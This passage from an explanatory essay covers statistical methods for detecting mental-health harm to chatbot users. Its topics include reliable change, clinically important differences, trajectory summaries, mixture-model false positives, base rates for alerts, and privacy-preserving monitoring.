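| 2 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Psychologists still disagree about the reliable change index. McAleavey, in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, warns that it is insufficient or invalid for several of its uses, while *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (2022) defends it as useful. The index's false positives matter especially in chatbot studies. Even if nobody's condition changes, it will classify about 25 of every 1,000 users as reliably deteriorated, so a count of such users means little without a comparison group.

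A reliable change may still be too small to matter. The minimal clinically important difference is the smallest change that matters to patients. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) estimated it by interviewing 400 primary-care patients four times, two weeks apart. Patients completed the PHQ-9 and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than at the last visit. Among those with moderate symptoms, a fall of about 1.7 points best separated patients who felt better from those who felt the same.

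A three-point rise on the PHQ-9 may matter to a user even though it is too small to distinguish reliably from measurement error in one person. Researchers can still establish an average rise of three points across a few hundred people, because individual errors largely cancel out.

The 1.7-point threshold is only a rough guide to harm, because it describes improvement. Scores changed less in patients who felt worse than in those who felt better, so the threshold for noticing harm might be lower. The questionnaire also worked poorly for people with mild symptoms, who may be more like the typical chatbot user. Among those who said they felt better, only 35% had improved by more than the threshold. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) accounts for starting severity by finding the change that gives someone with a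 particular initial score a 50% chance of feeling better.

Noticing a change is also a low bar. As Kounali and colleagues acknowledge, a patient may notice an improvement that has no clinical importance.

### Expressed symptoms and real harm

Even a large, reliable rise in symptoms may predict harm poorly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that the relationship between expressed symptoms and real-world harm is nonlinear. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 0.1% for users with distress scores up to 8 and 2% for those above 8. If everyone scores 5, the overall risk is 0.1%. If half score 1 and half score 9, the average score is still 5, but the overall risk is about 1%.

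One clinical argument is that more severe language does not always mean more risk. Sometimes the patients at highest risk say the least, while others with disorganised speech and beliefs far from reality endanger nobody. If so, rescaling a text score cannot turn it into a measure of danger. The argument rests on clinical experience, so nobody yet knows how often the severity of language in chatbot logs is a poor guide to risk.

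Morrin and colleagues recommend asking people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then track their sleep and behaviour. For severe outcomes, clinicians could report suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link donated transcripts to records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people used the chatbot without such an outcome.

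### Five ways to summarise a trajectory

Researchers also have to decide which part of a trajectory matters. Here are invented distress scores, from 0 to 10, for two people who use a chatbot for six weeks and then stop.

| User | Week 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both score 4 at the end of week 6, so a before-and-after study would treat them as identical. The area under the curve measures total exposure by multiplying the average of each pair of neighbouring scores by the time between them and adding up the results:

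$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{Y_{ik}+Y_{i,k+1}}{2}\,(t_{k+1}-t_k)$$

The table compares this with other summaries, assuming that distress moved in a straight line between measurements.

| Summary | Carla | Dan | Who fared worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final change, weeks 0 to 6 | +2 | +2 | Neither |
| Area under the curve | 31 | 23 | Carla |
| Peak | 6 | 9 | Dan |
| Weeks above 5 | 4 | 1.3 | Carla |
| Weeks above 7 | 0 | 0.7 | Dan |
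| Change remaining four weeks after stopping | 0 | +2 | Dan |

Moving the threshold from 5 to 7 reverses the ranking. The best summary measure depends on the harm. Peak distress may matter most for a suicidal crisis, and time above a threshold may matter most when someone sleeps poorly for weeks. Persistence matters most for a false belief.

Each summary can also mislead. The area includes a user's starting level, so someone who is always distressed has a large area without any drift. It also grows with the length of the study, so MedCalc's *Serial measurements* describes dividing it by the observation time, which gives averages of 5.2 for Carla and 3.8 for Dan. The peak tends to rise with the number of measurements. If a user's true distress never changes and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average,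 and the highest of 40 about 2.2. Heavy users would seem to have worse crises because researchers scored them more often.

*Cumulative and variable depression symptom exposure and incident dementia* (Hou, Ming and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these summaries to 23,305 older adults in four long-running surveys. A larger area under the curve for depression symptoms and more time above a cut-off both predicted more dementia. People whose symptoms stayed high for four years had a dementia hazard 2.7 to 3.9 times that of people with no such period.

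All the summaries came from the same three depression scores, so the study can't easily show whether total exposure or duration matters more. Early dementia could also cause depression. The researchers chose the cut-off that best separated people by their later dementia risk, which tends to exaggerate the difference. *Multidimensional Depressive Symptom Exposure and Incident Cognitive Decline* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by searching only near the established clinical cut-off and then repeating the analysis with the established value. Researchers running a chat study should choose their summary and threshold before anyone sees the results.

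### An average that hides a harmed minority

Suppose that distress runs from 0 to 1. It falls by 0.002 per turn in 95% of users and rises by 0.03 in the other 5%. The average slope is

$$0.95 \times (-0.002) + 0.05 \times 0.03 = -0.0004$$

Over 20 turns, distress rises by 0.6 in one user in twenty. The assistant still seems slightly beneficial on average because distress falls by 0.04 in the rest.

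A growth curve with random slopes would detect that users differ, but its usual assumption that slopes are normally distributed would misdescribe how they differ. The slopes in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.007. A normal distribution with that spread would have 48% of users getting worse, mostly slowly, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 rising as fast as 0.03.

Plotting each user's estimated slope can reveal the harmed minority if conversations are long enough. With the noise assumed in the earlier growth-curve example, chance alone would give about 7% of unharmed users an estimated slope above 0.03 in 10-turn conversations, but almost none in 34-turn conversations.

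Quantile regression models a chosen percentile of the scores instead of their average. For the percentile $\tau$, written as a fraction, the simplest version is

$$Q_\tau(Y_{it} \mid t) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,t$$

In the example, suppose everyone starts at the same underlying level and scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 20 turns, the median falls by about 0.03 while the 98th percentile rises by about 0.4. Tracking percentiles doesn't require assuming that users fall into separate groups. However, different people may occupy the same percentile at different turns, so researchers still need individual trajectories to find out whether the same users keep getting worse.

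### Mixture models can invent groups

A growth mixture model looks for groups directly. It assumes that users belong to $K$ hidden classes, each with its own growth curve:

$$f(Y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k f_k(Y_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is user $i$'s whole set of scores, $\pi_k$ is the share of users in class $k$, and $f_k$ describes the trajectories typical of that class. In the example, an ideal analysis would find two classes containing 95% and 5% of users. Researchers usually fit models with different numbers of classes and choose among them with a criterion such as the BIC.

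Several classes can also be a convenient way to approximate one continuous distribution, as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) note that researchers often want to interpret the classes as real groups anyway. Mistaking the classes for real groups is more likely when the data are skewed. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Extending Growth Mixture Models Using Continuous Non-Elliptical Distributions* that a model made of normal distributions needs more than one class to fit such data. Distress scores from chat logs are probably skewed, since most messages express little distress and a few express a lot.

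Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* by simulating people who all belonged to one group. The table shows how often the BIC wrongly indicated two classes when the model assumed normal distributions.

| People per sample | Normal data | Clearly skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 15% |
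| 800 | 3% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 100% |

When the scores were skewed, more data worsened the error of finding a second class that didn't exist, so having a huge chat log doesn't prevent it. Skew-t models, which allow for skewness and heavy tails, almost never found a false second class. But the simulations contained no real second class, so they don't show whether these models would detect one.

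Mixture models can also miss real groups. Shader and Beauchaine (2021), in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling*, simulated 1,955 combinations of conditions. The models often found several groups when there was only one, and too few when there were two to four. With two groups, they performed well only if one group changed steeply. They might therefore detect a minority of users who spiral quickly but miss a minority who deteriorate slowly.

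Researchers can avoid mixture models by defining serious deterioration in advance and counting it in a randomised trial. If 5% of 1,000 users deteriorate with one assistant and 2% of another 1,000 do with a neutral one, the difference is 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.6). Searching for vulnerable subgroups afterwards is riskier, because each test adds another chance of a false positive.

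### Most individual warnings would be wrong

Suppose that a developer wants to warn individual users or refer them for help. The share of alerts that are correct depends on sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and the share of users in serious trouble, $p$:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{Se\,p}{Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)}$$

If 1 user in 1,000 is in serious trouble, then 100 in every 100,000 are. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of them. With 99% specificity, it also flags 999 of the other 99,900 users, so only about 8% of its alerts (90 of 1,089) are correct.

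| Specificity | False alerts per 100,000 users | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 999 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 90% |

Repeated checks produce more false alerts. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year. In practice, errors would probably cluster among users such as horror writers, so fewer users would get a false alert but some would get many. False alerts would also accumulate with repeated checks for early-warning signals of a sudden shift.

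An alert that is usually wrong may still be worthwhile if the response is mild. With 11 false alerts for each correct one, an intervention does more good than harm only if its benefit to someone in trouble is more than 11 times its harm to someone flagged by mistake. Displaying a helpline number could easily meet that condition. Ending the conversation might not, and could also hurt the person in trouble. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a therapist walking out when a session gets difficult, and note that people who end psychotherapy early tend to have worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

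### Benefits and who sets the threshold

Averaging also assumes that one person's benefit can cancel another's harm. In the earlier example, 15 users whose distress falls by 0.04 offset one whose distress rises by 0.6. A developer and the harmed user's family might disagree about whether that is acceptable. Studies can report the share of users who seriously deteriorate alongside the average benefit, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each.

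The same person can also experience both benefit and harm. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A user could value that relief while losing sleep to late-night chats, and a single wellbeing score would not show both effects.

Medicine offers two precedents for setting a threshold. A UK guideline body once proposed that a change of three points on a depression scale was clinically important, based only on the opinion of an expert group. Kounali and colleagues used patients' judgements instead. Users' judgements should matter for chatbots too, but they may be unreliable when the suspected harm is a false belief, because someone convinced of a delusion may feel much better. Morrin and colleagues describe people who report a "spiritual awakening" with a chatbot, which is not a recognised illness but can be destabilising. Clinicians, users and relatives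 could reasonably disagree about whether such a change is harmful. Leaving the decision to the developer alone creates a conflict of interest, since a lower threshold for harm could mean more interventions and fewer satisfied customers.

### The privacy cost

To detect a gradual decline, a system has to keep some record of a person's mental state, which could itself cause harm if it leaked or if the company used it for advertising. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, asking for consent and limiting how long companies keep the data. Monitoring could also make people less candid, so the system might miss users who hide their distress.

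Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds random noise to data before sending it. In a simple version, the device answers the question "Is this user in serious trouble?" truthfully 75% of the time and sends the opposite answer otherwise. Researchers can then estimate the true share of users in serious trouble with the same formula that corrects a judge's labels for known error rates, setting both sensitivity and specificity to 75%.

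The noise keeps the company from being sure about any individual, but it also makes estimates much less precise. If 1 user in 1,000 is in trouble, researchers would need about 750 times as many users to estimate that rate as precisely as they could without the noise. The method also can't be used to warn individuals, because it works by making each person's answer unreliable. A developer could instead run the detector on the user's own device and show any warning only to that user, but then nobody else would know that the person needed help.
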